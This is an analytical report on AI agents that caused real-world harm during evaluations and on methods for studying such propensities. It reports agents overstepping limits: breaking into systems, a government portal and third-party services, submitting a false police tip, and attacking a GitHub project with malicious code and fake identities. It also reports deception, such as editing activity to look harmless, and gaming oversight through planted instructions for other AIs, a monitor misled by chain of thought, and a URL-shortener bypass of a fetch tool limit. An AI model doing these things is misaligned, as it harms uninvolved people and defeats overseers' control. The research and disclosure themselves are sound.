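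Anthropic then changed the evidence just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. With stronger technical signs of a real network, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%, much as before. When a single line stated that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

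Reminders about scope soon lost much of their effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message limiting it to the systems named in its task came immediately before its next action, 40% of the time when the message came three turns earlier, and never without a reminder. A rule in the initial prompt might therefore have had little effect after hundreds of actions, unless the harness repeated it. Anthropic's advice on phrasing boundaries is sensible, but these results suggest that phrasing alone may not be enough during a long run.

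The model's account of its surroundings also misled a monitor. Anthropic uses another language model to check transcripts after the fact, and this monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor flagged about half of the actions when Anthropic removed the chain of thought and showed it only the messages, tool calls and results.

### Why the internal research model stopped

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, tried harder to find out where it was. After losing its target, it ran tests to see whether the internet was real. It found genuine security certificates, but a well-known public storage location was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. It concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet and that the machines near its old target belonged to other competitors.

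The research model's reading of the evidence was biased, though less so than Mythos 5's. During the run, it counted 31% of the results as signs of the real internet. Another copy of the model, shown the same results one at a time, counted 66%.

The model finally recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about this because the newest of the three models was the only one that had stopped by itself. The later replays weakened this argument, because the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time when it started from the same point.

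Recognising the company still affected whether the model stopped. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name and other details with plainly fictional ones, and always stopped when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real. The name gave the model a reason to stop in the original run, but in most replays the model continued despite it.

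Anthropic could not determine whether a model that has dismissed the evidence once tends to keep dismissing it, so it is unclear how lucky the outcome was. If it does, many runs might never stop. If instead each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about 43% of runs would stop within 100 actions.

Giving the model a working way to quit had a much larger effect. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a task it considered broken, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. In replays that began when the target had disappeared, the model quit within four turns every time. In replays that began later, while the model was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns 40% of the time. The first result is even stronger than the effect of the abort option in ImpossibleBench. The second suggests that the option to quit works better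 before an agent has settled on another explanation.

### An abort command that failed eight times

The early version of Opus 4.6 had a command for giving up. After accidentally cutting itself off from its target, the agent recognised that it could not finish the exercise and tried to abort. A misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. The command was what Gaver calls a false affordance. The agent could not end the exercise as instructed, although it could still reach outside the test network, which the prompt had indicated was impossible.

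The failed command explains why the run continued, but not everything the model did next. A careful person who could not end the exercise would probably have stopped work and waited for somebody to notice. The model never questioned whether it had permission to enter the systems it found. It considered that a target might belong to an unrelated party in only 1% of its reasoning passages, and referred to the targets as part of the exercise in 87%. Unlike Mythos 5, it never described its surroundings as simulated.

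Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to stop. The company has not replayed the run with a working command, so the experiment with the internal research model is the best available evidence of how much difference that would have made.

### How Anthropic's diagnosis changed

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It pointed out that the models had used an open connection without breaking out of anything, had pursued only the task they were given and arguably had good reason to think the targets were simulated. But it acknowledged that Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have.

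By 31 August, Anthropic had also identified two failures in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In its September assessment, Anthropic calls these biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude wrote.

After its September diagnosis, Anthropic still regards the configuration error as the immediate cause and believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It changed its mind about how reasonable the models' behaviour was once the connection was open. The replays of Mythos 5 are the strongest reason for the change, since a model that had simply misread its environment should have behaved differently when the evidence improved.

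The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures, because a single partner built all the environments. This explains how four models came to have the same unintended access, but not why one ignored the question of permission and another explained away signs that its targets were real. Such behaviour can also occur when internet access is intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in tests where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled it.

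### Replications in simulated environments

Because replays begin with a record in which things have already gone wrong, Anthropic also built new scenarios in which models started from the beginning. In these, an AI auditor simulated the surroundings and tried to elicit bad behaviour.

One scenario was a misconfigured hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as publishing a harmful package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of 150 runs. Another scenario consisted of ordinary software and data tasks that a model could not complete without probing or crossing the limits of its sandbox.

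| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the hacking exercise. Anthropic also describes it as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's own results show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6. A single score for recklessness would not show that Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the second scenario but took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs.

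The rates are hard to apply to real situations because the auditor adapted its approach to draw out harmful actions, and nobody knows how often a deployed agent meets an impossible task with unclear permissions. The models were also in a simulation this time. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 reasoned as if either the whole environment or the people in it were fake, and it was right about that. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had also described their surroundings as simulated when they acted harmfully.

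A replication therefore cannot fully reproduce the error behind the original incidents, in which models treated real systems as simulated, but it can test whether a model takes a harmful action after convincing itself that nothing is real. This matters because agents often can't tell a good simulation from a real system.

A third scenario imitated parts of the attack on Hugging Face, including a message board where other agents had left notes. None of the eight models in the table carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks with exploitable scoring carried it out in 38% of runs. Ordinary Opus 4.8 never did, so the additional training explains the difference.

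### What the replays show about attribution

Anthropic also compared models in the original incidents by placing them at the points where the first three had been about to take a harmful step. The table shows approximately how often each model did not proceed on its next turn.

| Next step in the original run | Model from the incident | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to publish the package | Mythos 5: 23% | 100% | 85% |
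| Attacking machines near the old target | Internal research model: close to 0% | Close to 0% | 75% |
| Approaching the real company with the matching name | Opus 4.7: 17% | 48% | 82% |

Opus 5 always held back in the first situation and almost never in the second, so its behaviour in one would not have predicted its behaviour in the other. As Lewontin argued about interacting causes, neither the model nor the situation has a fixed share of the blame. The comparison covers only one turn, and each model was continuing another's work, so it does not show how Opus 5 would have acted over a whole run.

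Closing the internet connection would have prevented all of the incidents. In the replays, with the connection open, a prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 and an early exit stopped the internal research model. Mythos 5 needed an explicit statement that its target was real or a very recent reminder of its scope, while many other models at the same point would have stopped without either. The Mythos 5 incident therefore depended more on the model than an investigator could have concluded from the misconfiguration alone.

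Mythos 5's training may explain part of its behaviour. Anthropic had prepared some training tasks with a legitimate obstacle that rewarded the model only for accepting that it could not finish. The company left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made models lazy, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took the same partly trained model that the released version had started from and trained it with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the partly trained model averaged about 5.2, the released model about 4.1 and the experimental version about 2.8.

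Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may have made its models more likely to assume they were in one whenever they were unsure. In a small fraction of its training runs, Mythos 5 had justified reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning, correctly, that a website was simulated. However, Anthropic did not find a single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

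The number of incidents is not enough to work out how often an open connection leads to an intrusion. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in the initial review, but that total includes runs in which an agent could have obtained internet access and never did. Working out the rate would also require knowing how many agents reached the internet and left real systems alone.

In August, a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model broke into another company's service. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

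Nearly all the evidence about Claude comes from Anthropic, which relied heavily on language models to classify the results. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR had apparently not published its findings by early November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November, is a separate study of how much AI speeds up the company's research.

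## Agents given access to live websites

Anthropic's agents reached the internet by accident in the misconfigured hacking tests, but other agents have been given live access because their tasks involved downloading software, researching a subject or using web pages. In summer 2026, some of these agents tried to get malicious code into a public software project, sent the police an invented witness statement and broke into a government health portal. Anthropic has since cut its internal evaluations off from the live web, which protects outsiders but means those evaluations no longer test agents in the setting where many deployed agents work.

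### 122 runs at the AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, concerns a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks, for example to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total.

Each agent worked in a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally stop a released model from helping with attacks.

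Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that they were safer. If those runs were evenly divided, each model had about nine, and a model with Mythos 5's rate would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without such an action.

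AISI describes four kinds of behaviour as the most significant.

| Behaviour | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Attacking the software supply chain | Proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it |
| Approaching people directly | Sent messages and files to persuade people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code |
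| Planting hidden instructions | Left text where it expected other AI systems to read and obey it |
| Working with other agents | Offered on GitHub to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts and files, which later agents found and used |

One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single line of activity. It researched the project's maintainers before inventing the identities. When somebody publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

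GitHub is designed to let strangers open accounts, propose changes and comment on each other's work. The agent used these functions in the ordinary way, but for a purpose that GitHub prohibits. AISI had thought of the internet mainly as a place to get tools, and says it did not anticipate that agents would use it to act against real people. The Record notes that this agent's main strategy was social, whereas the agents in the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic incidents had exploited infrastructure.

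### AISI's explanation

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent kept looking for ways to complete its task. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that every solution lay outside the intended scope. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position when they turned to their message board after being given impossible tasks. But some agents at AISI went beyond the scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so the belief that the task was impossible within scope cannot be the whole explanation.

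According to Out-Law, AISI acknowledged in its technical report that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training. However, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that OpenAI said both of its agent's actions broke rules on internet access. Both statements could be true if the prompt allowed internet use for certain purposes without listing what was forbidden.

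Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In the misconfigured tests, a false statement in the prompt had made this kind of mistake more likely. Here the internet access was intentional, so a hidden connection cannot explain the mistake.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have changed what the model did. They started from the point in the run where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and had the harness condense the history into a summary. They then inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the summary, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some copies of the run they let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its tool calls. In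 others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

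This looks worse than Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, in which a one-line correction always stopped Mythos 5's original plan. The two experiments do not contradict each other, because they used different plans and inserted the information differently, but they show that a correction that works in one run may fail in another.

Some of Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were plainly bad. The project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The file accurately reflected how the project was run, and the model interpreted it in a way that suited its plan.

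### A false tip about a real killing

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) includes cases that began with much more ordinary work than the hacking tasks given to AISI's agents. It covers four kinds of action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its fetch tool.

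Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the intrusions it disclosed in July and September.

Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. On 18 July it landed on a page about an unsolved homicide, with a Philadelphia police form for anyone who had information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's submission, which said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

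A model can read a web form like any other text on a page, but submitting the form also has effects outside the page. Here it created a police record. The form was a good signifier because it correctly showed that people could use it to send information. The model broke the convention that only people who know something about a killing should report it. The form can't enforce this convention because a tip line has to accept statements from strangers.

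Anthropic's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any "destructive" submission. They did not prohibit submitting forms in general, and "destructive" describes deleting a record better than inventing one. A ban on all forms would have closed this gap but also blocked search boxes, which can use the same kind of text field and button as a witness statement form. The two differ mainly in who receives the text.

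The model showed poor judgement. A careful person practising on web forms would have stopped before pressing the button, and wouldn't have needed to be told not to make up evidence. But the pages were selected at random, so nobody had checked where their forms led, and the same mistake would have been harmless on a replica of the page.

The notification email went to spam, and the police told reporters that nobody had passed the tip on for investigation. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew the tip existed until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September. If the email had not gone to spam, the police might have sent a detective to look for a witness who did not exist.

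### How a URL shortener restores a missing ability

A fetch tool takes a web address and returns the contents of the page. A URL shortener is a free service that stores a long address and provides a short one that forwards visitors to it.

A fetch tool might reject any address above a certain length. If an agent can submit a long address to a URL shortener, perhaps through a browser, it gets a short address that the tool accepts. The tool then follows the redirect, as browsers do, and returns the page at the long address. The shortener and the fetch tool both work normally, but together they give the agent an ability that the fetch tool's designer had withheld.

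How much this matters depends on why the limit exists. If the designer only wanted to avoid clumsy requests, the agent has found a workaround that many programmers would readily use. But an address can also carry information out, because anything an agent writes into it is sent to the server. If the limit is meant to restrict that, the shortener defeats it, and the company that runs the shortener also sees the full address.

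Someone who reviewed only the fetch tool would conclude that an agent could not open long addresses, which Gaver would call a correct rejection. On the open web, a link shortener makes the same action possible, so it becomes a hidden affordance. Box surfing was a similar combination, but the hide-and-seek arena had only two kinds of movable object. The web contains more services than anyone could list, and their owners change them without telling the people who run agents. Blocking the well-known shorteners would help only a little, since other sites can forward visitors too. The tool would have to apply its length limit to every address it is forwarded to.

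### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent had gone further in June, also during a task that did not call for hacking. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a website where Services Australia publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme it is responsible for. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data from the site.

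According to OpenAI's email to the agency, the agent discovered that it could run commands on the server through the portal's public interface without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted data or kept its access.

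Like the police form, the portal let visitors act as well as read. Its owners meant people to use it to request tables of statistics. The flaw also made it possible to run commands through the portal, though nothing on the page would have suggested this to an ordinary visitor. The agent was trying to find data, and the flaw gave it another way to continue after the first agency's site had blocked it. A human researcher would normally have asked for access or used the published figures.

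OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may have affected three other government systems. According to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026), Albanese said there was no sign so far that the agent had reached personal information, which agrees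 with OpenAI's account. The government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### The case for disconnecting evaluations

Anthropic responded to its own findings by turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that the ban will last until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The time it took to discover the three incidents is a good reason for the ban.

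| Incident | When the agent acted | When the organisation running it noticed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | 25–28 July | 28 July | Security staff saw traffic going through an anonymity network |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI reviewed old runs |
| Police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic found it in test logs |

AISI was quickest, containing the incident within about an hour of the alert. But AISI depended on general security monitoring, which detected the agent's unusual traffic. A false tip sent through an ordinary web form would not produce such traffic.

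Live tests put people at risk who have not agreed to take part, such as software maintainers or police departments, who get no benefit and often no warning. Testers also can't inspect the whole web beforehand, and the police tip shows how easily a list of prohibited actions can miss something. AISI (2026) argued in October that evaluation environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. Only physical constraints can come close to that standard, the simplest being to disconnect the agent from the web.

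### The case for keeping some live access

Customers use agents on live websites to search for information, fill in forms and change code, so if developers never test on the web, some failures will first appear with customers. Nobody would have learned that Claude invents witness statements or uses URL shorteners in this way from a test environment that lacked a tip form or a shortener, and it is hard to see why anyone would have thought to include either tool.

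Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays, but they think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that somebody might be testing its alignment.

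A model that thinks nobody is real may do things it would avoid on a site it took to be live, so a simulation can overstate the danger as well as hide it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated. The behaviour of Mythos 5 supports this recommendation, since it also called real people simulated.

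Giving agents live access does not fully solve the problem of realism. AISI's agents worked on the real internet and dealt with real people, but Mythos 5 still described the maintainer as part of the test.

### Recorded and simulated websites

For many tests, a copy of a website works almost as well as the live site. Researchers can use a recorded page to check whether an agent finds a fact, follows a link or fills in a form correctly, and they can show every model the same page. A copy of the police form could have accepted the model's statement and stored it where only Anthropic would see it. The researchers would still have learned that the model was willing to submit a false tip, but the police would never have received one. In such cases, researchers learn nearly everything from the attempted violation, and letting it take effect adds mostly harm.

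Recordings of websites are less useful when an agent goes somewhere unexpected, because they contain replies only to requests that somebody has already made. A recording of the Medicare portal's public tables would have returned an error when the agent probed it, and the flaw would have stayed hidden. A complete working copy of the portal's software might have reproduced the flaw, but OpenAI could not have made one without the agency's code.

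A language model can simulate a website and answer any request an agent makes. Järviniemi and colleagues used this method to let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, basing the simulated replies on information from the original run. Such a simulation can show what an agent does if a maintainer objects to its code, but not how a particular maintainer would object or which flaws exist in a real portal. Simulations are therefore better for measuring how a model responds to a known opportunity than for finding opportunities nobody has thought of.

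Read-only access is a weak compromise because the web does not reliably separate reading from writing. OpenAI's agents edited the German wiki through requests that were supposed only to fetch pages, and the Medicare agent got in through an interface for requesting statistics. A more reliable compromise would let agents reach only sites whose owners have agreed to the test, and would hold any submission until a person or a monitor has checked it. This would preserve real software and real network behaviour but lose most of the web's variety.

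AISI is building detailed network controls for its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. Testers now have to justify internet access instead of having it by default. AISI has also been searching old runs for similar behaviour, and had searched about 40,000 by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic's ban is the right default for a task like the one given to Haiku 4.5, because the company would have learned almost as much from a copy of the form. The ban is harder to justify as a permanent rule. Anthropic can test its monitoring on transcripts of past incidents, but a monitor that detects a false police tip may miss the next unexpected behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release should no longer be the main means of control, and that developers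 should rely more on gradual deployment with live monitoring. Gradual deployment would restore some of the realism that disconnected tests lack, but it would also expose outsiders to some of the same risks, so the monitoring would have to work much faster than it did in June and July.

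## Experiments that change the environment and keep the model fixed

Each incident on a live website involved one model in one environment, so the incident alone can't show whether a different tool or instruction would have prevented it. To find out, researchers can run the same model many times in two versions of an environment that differ in one feature, and compare how often it does something harmful. They then repeat the comparison with other models, since a feature that strongly affects one model may hardly affect another.

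### Main effects and interactions

Let *p*(*M*, *E*) be the probability that model *M* takes a certain harmful action during one run in environment *E*. A model's behaviour varies from run to run, so researchers estimate this probability from the share of runs that include the action. If *E*₁ is *E*₀ with one added feature, the effect of that feature on the model is *p*(*M*, *E*₁) − *p*(*M*, *E*₀). The action has to be possible in both versions. The simulated bank did not meet this condition, because models without the payment tool could not make a forbidden transfer.

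A feature's main effect is its average effect across the models tested. There is an interaction if the effect differs between models. The table gives an example with invented numbers, where the feature is an instruction to work independently and the harmful action is deleting files without asking.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 4% | +2 points |
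| Model B | 20% | 34% | +14 points |

The main effect is 8 percentage points, which describes neither model well. The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 12 points.

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. The odds of an action are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 20:80. The instruction roughly doubles the odds for both models, from 2:98 to 4:96 and from 20:80 to 34:66, so there is almost no interaction on this scale. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many files an agent will delete, while odds are more useful for comparing models with very different starting rates. No change of scale would remove the interaction in the earlier full-disk example, where only model B with a shell ever deleted files.

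### How many runs are enough

If an action has probability *p*, the share of *n* independent runs in which it occurs has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 300 runs in each cell of the table, model A's increase of 2 points would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. An interaction is harder to measure than a main effect because it subtracts one model's difference from the other's instead of averaging them, which doubles the standard error. Measuring it as precisely as the main effect would take four times as many runs.

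A test without any failures can also be weak evidence. An agent that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent runs without a failure. By the usual 95% standard, 300 clean runs are therefore still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%, or about 10,000 failures in a million tasks.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If the failure rate *p* is small, the probability of *n* clean runs is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to about 5% when *np* is 3. The upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean runs is therefore about 3/*n*, so researchers would need 30,000 clean runs to bring it down to one in 10,000.

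### Twelve factors in eleven environments

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used this approach at the UK's AI Security Institute, collecting 628,653 runs from 23 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Across eleven environments based on six scenarios, they measured "unsanctioned behaviour", in which a model acts on its own against norms or people's intentions.

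| The model's job | Example of unsanctioned behaviour | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Handling a company's email | Leaking information about a spying operation after a fake request from the US Department of Justice | 3 |
| Drafting an employee's emails | Failing to send a requested email that opposes a purchase of computer chips | 1 |
| Choosing which Slack messages a chief executive should see | Leaving out a message that recommends discontinuing the AI | 3 |
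| Filtering spam | Marking a security alert about an AI as spam | 1 |
| Reviewing security alerts | Failing to escalate a report that an AI may have copied itself elsewhere | 2 |
| Reviewing transcripts of tests | Recommending that an AI be deployed although it had engaged in reward hacking | 1 |

The researchers varied twelve factors in these environments. They called six of them strategic because these should matter to an agent working out how best to achieve its goals.

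| Strategic factors | Other factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the AI a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned actions |
| Whether people's goals conflict with the AI's | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Whether somebody plans to replace or restrict the AI | Instructions about how to reason |
| Whether a person will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
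| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether people can see its reasoning | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

Some factors had as many as eight possible values, so a fully equipped environment had about 7.4 million combinations, too many to test them all. The researchers instead chose each factor's value at random and independently for every run, so that a single run provided some information about every factor.

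Järviniemi and colleagues' first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they modified them until some appeared. This creates a risk of circular reasoning. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario that includes a threat to the AI until the model misbehaves, the rate of misbehaviour will be high partly because they picked that exact version. The rate will then probably fall when they remove the threat, even if the threat made no difference. To reduce this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their modifications on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. They still favoured conditions they expected to cause trouble, such as a conflict of goals, which was present in 75% of runs.

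### The statistical model

To estimate the effect of each factor, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which expresses the probability of unsanctioned behaviour as

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*₁(*F*₁) − … − *c*₁₂(*F*₁₂))).

Here *F*₁ to *F*₁₂ are the values of the factors in a run. The number *b* is a starting level, which differs for each model in each environment. Each *c* is how much the chosen value of a factor raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds. Adding to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds, so every factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the values of the other factors.

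If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs and a conflict of goals doubles the odds, the rate rises to about 9.5%. If adding an instruction to avoid misaligned actions then halves the odds, the rate returns to 5%. The researchers prefer odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

The equation assumes that the factors' effects add up on this scale. This is the exception Lewontin allowed, in which each cause has a definite contribution of its own. The researchers tested a few possible interactions between factors and found none significant, but they did not look much further, thinking that such interactions would be small and hard to measure.

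They also checked the equation's fit by repeating some combinations until each had 30 runs. With extra factors specific to each scenario, the equation captured about half of the explainable variation on average. In many cases the twelve factors alone captured much less, so a large part of the behaviour depended on other features of the scenarios or on combinations the equation leaves out.

### The largest and smallest effects

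The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Adding a goal or a conflict of goals increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the combinations of model and environment where it had a clear effect. The name of the reasoning tag had very little effect.

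Whether the unsanctioned action would work also had only a small effect. In one version, the model could withhold an email, but the sender was due to meet the recipient later that day. If models were carefully planning to bring about an outcome, this should have mattered more. The researchers regard the result as some evidence that models respond more to salient parts of the story than to consequences. The comparison was not quite fair, because the conflict of goals had stronger signifiers, in Norman's sense. Some environments discussed the conflict over several paragraphs, while the information that an action would fail could be as inconspicuous as a calendar entry.

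Strategic factors explained slightly more than half of the variation that the equation captured, and between 30% and 70% for most models. The researchers calculated this share by adding the strategic factors to the equation before the other six, then after them, and averaging how much they improved it each time. The same rule would attribute the deleted files equally to the model and the shell. The share also depends on which conditions the researchers included and how often. For instance, if every run had given the model a goal, the presence of a goal could not have explained any of the variation. Järviniemi and colleagues find it unclear what to conclude from the figure.

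More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of this came from the scenario about buying chips. In that scenario, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the requested email. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned, although it may have been sensible. When they excluded their four most ambiguous environments, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

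More irrelevant material was associated with more unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and less in Meta's, and it made almost no difference to Google's. An average across all the models would have hidden these differences.

### When averages hide the effect

In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated versions of Slack, Gmail and three other Google services, and tested whether two features of the environment interact. One was a set of "skills", files that explain how to use each service. The other was a general prompt with five safety rules and five rules about working thoroughly. Each cell of the table shows how often agents took an unsafe action, such as sharing a confidential file with an outsider, in about 120 runs.

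| Model and harness | Neither | Prompt only | Skills only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 0% | 13% | 48% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0% | 17% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 4% | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 1% | 15% | 21% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0% | 15% | 9% | 13% |

In the first row, the prompt raised the rate by 13 points for agents without skills and lowered it by 15 points for agents with them, an interaction of about −28 points. The prompt's main effect was only −1 point because these opposite changes nearly cancelled out. For Sonnet in Claude Code, the interaction was about −22 points.

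The agents in the first column completed at most 10% of the ordinary tasks, and many of those in OpenClaw stopped within three steps, so their low rates do not show that they were careful. The prompt helped them get further, which also gave them more chances to do harm. Agents with skills could already do the work, so the prompt's safety rules had harmful actions to prevent. Anyone testing a safety measure should therefore use agents that can do the job.

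Averages across models can hide opposite effects. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on benchmarks for bias, truthfulness and similar properties. One arrangement split each question among several copies of the model and combined their answers, which lowered safety scores by 7.3 points on average. But on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. Splitting the questions also changed the test itself, because most of the copies no longer saw the multiple-choice options. In a separate comparison, changing from multiple-choice to open questions shifted scores by about 5 to 20 points on several benchmarks.

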